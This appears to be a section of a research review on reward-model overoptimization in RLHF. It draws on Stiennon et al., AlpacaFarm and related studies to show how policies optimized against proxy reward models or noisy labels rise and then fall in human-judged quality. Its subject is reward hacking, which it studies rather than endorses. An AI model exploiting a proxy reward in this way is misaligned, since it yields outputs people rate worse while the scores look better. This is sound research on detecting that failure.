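Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used labelers' choices between pairs of summaries to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how far a policy could be optimized against a reward model before its summaries got worse, they used PPO to train a range of policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the weight on the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

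Labelers judged that a little optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, they liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

The policies ended up at very different distances from the starting policy. Three trained with penalty weights of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats away, and another reached 250 nats. Halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05 moved the policy five times as far, which makes it easy to overshoot a peak by accident.

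This experiment used no gold model, so the decline can't be an artifact of one. Independent Gaussian noise in the reward model's scores can't explain it either, because with such noise a higher score never lowers the expected quality.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post, or about 6.6 nats. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used ROUGE to choose the summaries, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level. These human judgements confirm that a better proxy can be optimized further before quality falls. Gao and colleagues later found the same when they enlarged their proxies.

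Like Gao and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, but they used human labelers. They found that, at the same average reward, the labelers judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, though the PPO policy had a higher KL divergence.

They also measured how often different judges agreed with a labeler about two summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model. The table compares a model trained only on demonstrations with one tuned on human feedback.

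| Judge compared with a labeler | Model trained on demonstrations | Model tuned on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

All three rates are lower for the tuned model. The reward model's agreement fell by about as much as a second person's, so the drop doesn't show that the reward model had become worse than a human judge. The pairs may have been harder to tell apart, and the 60.4% has a standard error of almost 6 points. ROUGE's agreement, however, fell to chance, even though nobody had optimized this model for ROUGE. A fixed scorer's agreement with people before optimization can therefore overstate its agreement afterward.

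### AlpacaFarm's ranking of methods

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether conclusions from simulated labels hold for human ones. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations of instruction following. They then collected preferences between its answers to another 10,000 instructions, once from crowdworkers and once from simulated annotators, and trained several methods on each set of labels. Each kind of annotator judged the models trained on its own labels.

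Each of the 13 simulated annotators combined a prompt with one of three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003). For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for a thousand human labels.

This noisy pool isn't strictly a fixed gold scorer, because its judgement of the same pair can vary. The researchers also tried a single GPT-4 prompt with no randomness in its answers, which is much closer to a fixed scorer.

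The table gives each model's win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on outputs chosen by best-of-n, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair.

| Model | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
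| LLaMA 7B with 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA 7B with 10,000 demonstrations (the starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. It is this high partly because some comparisons are easy. Any reasonable judge would rank GPT-4 above a LLaMA 7B that has not been fine-tuned. Among the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94.

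That second figure is based on six models, two of which learned only from demonstrations. Only the other four (PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and Binary FeedME) provide evidence about preference methods. These four rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

People did not judge three other methods, which were tested only in simulation. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8%, though it had clearly beaten PPO in the IMDb sentiment experiment. Quark, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring outputs, had worked well for controlling features of generated text but did no better here than the starting model. Reward conditioning did worse. A method that succeeds on a simple target such as sentiment may therefore have little advantage when the task is to follow instructions.

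Two pairs of models rank in opposite order in the two columns. People preferred the model with 10,000 demonstrations to the one with 52,000, while the simulated judges preferred the model with the larger set. With 805 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither difference is large enough to be sure of.

People also ranked PPO slightly above ChatGPT, while the simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead. The human result is surprising, since ChatGPT was a much stronger model. But Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both people and the simulated judges tended to rate longer answers higher. In a later evaluation with somewhat different simulated judges, ChatGPT without this limit had a win rate of 89%, compared with 44% for PPO. The simulated judges may therefore have been more accurate about the two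 models than people were, even though they failed to predict the human ranking.

The simulation predicted the order of the methods better than the size of their gains. PPO improved on the starting model by about 10 points in simulation and 11 in human evaluation. Expert iteration improved on it by about 5 points in simulation and 1 in human evaluation. Binary FeedME made almost no difference in simulation but scored about 6 points below the starting model in human evaluation.

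Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt gave a worse ranking. With GPT-4 as both labeler and judge, best-of-1024 ranked far above PPO, whereas PPO ranked higher in the human results. The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority vote of three people about two thirds of the time, roughly as often as another person did. Human-level agreement on individual pairs was not enough to reproduce people's ranking of the methods.

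### Overoptimization with and without label noise

Labels from the GPT-4 annotator also failed to reveal overoptimization. The win rate rose and then fell as Dubois and colleagues optimized harder against human labels or labels from the noisy annotator pool. With GPT-4 labels it did not fall, so a developer relying on them would have kept optimizing for too long.

The researchers measured how inconsistent the annotators were by calculating how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. They called this the variance.

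| Source of training labels | Variance | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |
| Pool of 13 annotators, no labels flipped | 0.26 | No (best-of-n only) |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |

Flipping labels caused most of the overoptimization. Without flips, the pool of annotators still disagreed quite often, but its win rate kept rising with n. Overoptimization also seemed to appear when the researchers flipped GPT-4's labels, though it was strongest when they combined flips with the full pool.

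Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the smallest of these rates that produced overoptimization. Their simulation shows that label noise can reproduce the human pattern, but it isn't an independent prediction of human behavior, because they chose the noise level with that pattern in mind.

The variance figures also suggest that random noise does not fully explain the human curve. If the pool's annotators each choose the more popular answer 80% of the time on every pair, the variance is 0.26, and flipping 25% of the labels raises it to 0.43. Both values match the measurements. On the same assumption, flipping 17.5% of the labels gives about 0.39, which is above the human figure of 0.35, yet the researchers saw no overoptimization at that rate. Human labels may therefore produce overoptimization with less random noise than the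 simulation needs, perhaps because some human errors consistently favor the same kind of answer.

Noise in human labels also has a different pattern from random flips. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 85% on the easiest. Flipping a quarter of all labels affects easy comparisons as often as hard ones, so gibberish would beat a sensible answer a quarter of the time, a mistake few people would make.

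### How noise damages a proxy

Random flips don't favor any kind of text, but they still make optimization go wrong because some patterns appear only a few times in the data. With unlimited data, a proxy could learn the right order as long as fewer than half the labels were flipped, because the better answer would still win more often than it lost.

Suppose that 200 unusual features, such as a stock phrase or an odd layout, each decide three comparisons, and that the judge dislikes all of them. With clean labels, every one of these features loses all three comparisons, and the proxy can learn to avoid them. If 25% of labels are flipped, a feature wins at least two of its three comparisons with probability

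3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

A proxy that follows the majority will then overrate about 31 of the 200 features. Optimization will make these 31 more common but do little to increase the other 169. Although the errors in the labels were random, the errors in the optimized text will therefore all go in the same direction, toward the features that the proxy overrates.

More data reduces the damage. If each feature decided 15 comparisons instead of three, the majority would be wrong for only three or four of the 200 features.

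A deterministic gold scorer can therefore understate the problem. Its labels are less noisy than people's, so a proxy trained on the same number of comparisons has fewer errors to exploit. The gold score may then peak late, or not peak at all within the range tested. Coste et al. and Aouad et al. both repeated their experiments with noisy labels, which helps guard against this.

However, Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even without noisy labels, using smaller proxies and much larger values of n. The AlpacaFarm reward models were built on a 7-billion-parameter model, and best-of-n stopped at 1,024. The larger proxy and smaller maximum n may explain why no decline appeared with GPT-4's labels.

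In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a simple experiment to show that a proxy can fail without label noise. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with a reward model as the gold scorer. Their proxy matched the gold scores except among the highest-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. As n increased, the gold score of the summary chosen by best-of-n rose and then fell.

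Even an error limited to the top 5% of summaries had a noticeable effect from about n = 50. At that n, best-of-n chooses from the top 5% about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. A proxy with this fault would still look excellent on randomly chosen pairs.

Khalaf and colleagues also used a reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences to label datasets of 10,000 to 80,000 pairs for training small proxies. They made one version of each dataset with clean labels and another with 25% of the labels flipped, and trained proxies on each version with four random seeds. In the noisy runs they feature, the gold score rose and then fell with some proxies. This supports the simulated result, but the gold scorer is still a model of people's choices.

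### A realistic simulator as a source of labels

Dubois and colleagues found that people judged models trained on the noisy pool's labels to be worse than models trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels, even though the noisy pool imitated human labeling better.

| Model | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO trained on human labels | 55% |
| PPO trained on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
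| PPO trained on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |

Training on the noisy pool did not improve the starting model. The pool's labels contained deliberate mistakes, which helped the researchers study how methods handle them but made the labels less informative for training the reward model. GPT-4's consistent labels produced a better model, even though they had hidden overoptimization and misranked best-of-n and PPO.

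Researchers who want to study overoptimization with a simulated labeler therefore can't judge it by the quality of the models trained on its labels. A realistic curve in such a study also doesn't mean that the labels are suitable for training a product.

### Finding the peak

The best training settings in AlpacaFarm differed between human and simulated labels. For PPO, Dubois and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones. A developer who copied the simulated setting to train on human labels would therefore have applied a tenth of the penalty the researchers chose.

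They attribute the difference partly to the scale of the reward model's scores. Label noise limits this scale. If a quarter of labels are flipped, the better answer can win at most 75% of the time, so a reward model that fits these probabilities never puts one answer more than log 3, about 1.1 points, above another. Smaller score differences need a smaller penalty to balance them. But this limit alone probably doesn't explain a factor of ten, since human labels are noisy too.

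The number of training steps before the peak was more consistent between the two kinds of labels. With both, PPO usually peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps in a full run. Those runs used different penalties, though, so a similar number of steps doesn't imply a similar KL divergence.

For best-of-n, people could help locate the peak without judging a new set of outputs at every n. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method that needs true scores for only one set of outputs. Let q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at proxy percentile u. Best-of-n chooses an output at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its mean quality is

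∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1.

Once researchers have estimated q(u), they can calculate this for any n. Suppose quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls. Mean quality is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). It peaks at n = 12 and n = 13, where it is 3.6 times its value at n = 1, and returns to that value at n = 156.

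Khalaf and colleagues used scores from reward models, but human ratings could replace them. The ratings would have to concentrate on outputs that the proxy scores very highly. In best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, about 63% of the chosen outputs come from the top 0.1% by proxy score, and a random sample of a few hundred outputs would probably include none of these. The method also doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, which can make the policy produce outputs that it almost never produced before training.

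Their search for the peak relies on a theorem that true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose quality is 1 between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the proxy score and again above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else. Mean quality is then about 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The conclusion holds if quality rises up to some proxy percentile and falls after it. Without that assumption, someone who finds a peak can't be sure it is the only one.

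### Human labels as a proxy

Human judgements contain errors, so they are also a proxy for what researchers want. Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same one of four outputs.

| Pair of judges | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

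These figures come from an appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, so the figures must be mislabeled in one of the two passages. Either way, the labelers agreed with the researchers far less often than the researchers agreed with one another.

Training that follows such labels closely can produce a policy that mostly copies. Their summarization policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers strongly preferred its summaries to the reference summaries, but simply copying the first three sentences beat the tuned policy on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

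Copying had an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset. The tuned policy's summaries were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on reference summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so their preference for copied summaries partly reflected what the researchers had asked for.

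The choice of judge also changed which method ranked higher. Ziegler and colleagues tested a policy trained first on reference summaries and then on human choices. It scored higher on ROUGE than the policy trained only on human choices, but labelers preferred the latter on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. ROUGE measures similarity to the reference summaries, which the combined policy had learned to imitate, and the labelers favored copying, so neither ranking settles which policy wrote the better summaries.

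Collecting fresh labels during training had helped with summaries but not with sentiment. It can correct the reward model where the model disagrees with the labelers, but not the labelers' own mistakes. It also made the labelers harder to supervise, because some of a poor worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time the quality checks identified that person.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, changed how they collected labels. They sent out comparisons in large batches, trained labelers on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and stopped working with the weakest performers. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they are for choices between two summaries,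 where random guessing gives 50% agreement.

The new policy did not rely on copying. Measured by overlapping word pairs, its 6.7-billion-parameter version copied slightly less from Reddit posts than the model trained only on demonstrations. Simple copying methods also did poorly with these labelers on Reddit posts, whereas the earlier labelers had preferred a post's first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time. The researchers had also removed low-quality reference summaries, so the labelers' training may not explain the whole reversal. Still, measured human preference on nominally the same task had changed a great deal between the two studies.

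For news articles, even the better-trained labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54 for the references. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference. In 13, the reference summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The reference summaries came from "highlights" on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The labelers' judgements were mostly reasonable, since the references were poor. Poor references may also explain some of the apparent bias in the earlier study.

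More labels or more discussion can reduce disagreement. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. When researchers discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion is far too slow for tens of thousands of labels, but it could produce a small, much more reliable set of labels for checking a gold scorer.

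Checking against human judgements doesn't remove a preference that the judges share. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and answers with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators had similar preferences. Best-of-16 sampling roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters. The same group of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the results, so if they overvalued length, longer answers would raise the win rate even if they were no better.

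Some tasks may have no single human standard. Stiennon and colleagues thought it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. But for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, they warned against treating researchers' own labels as the gold standard and recommended including people from the groups the model affects.

### The shortage of recent human curves

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to track human judgements throughout optimization. Dai et al. wrote in 2025 that most research on overoptimization replaces human labeling and evaluation with a powerful gold model because of the cost. Khalaf et al., Raychev et al. and Aouad et al. all plotted their main curves with model scores. The best evidence that human judgements show the same rise and fall therefore comes from studies in 2020 and 2023, which used models much weaker than current ones and short tasks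 such as summarizing a post or answering a single instruction.

Having people judge three checkpoints would cost much less than measuring a full curve. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human judgements of one model on 805 instructions. At that rate, judging the starting policy, the policy at the gold score's peak and the final policy would cost $726, though longer answers or expert judges would cost more. If human approval fell by seven percentage points between the gold score's peak and the end of training, a comparison of this size would detect the fall about 80% of the time. Three checkpoints can't locate the peak in human approval precisely, but they could show whether approval, like the gold score, had fallen by the end of training.
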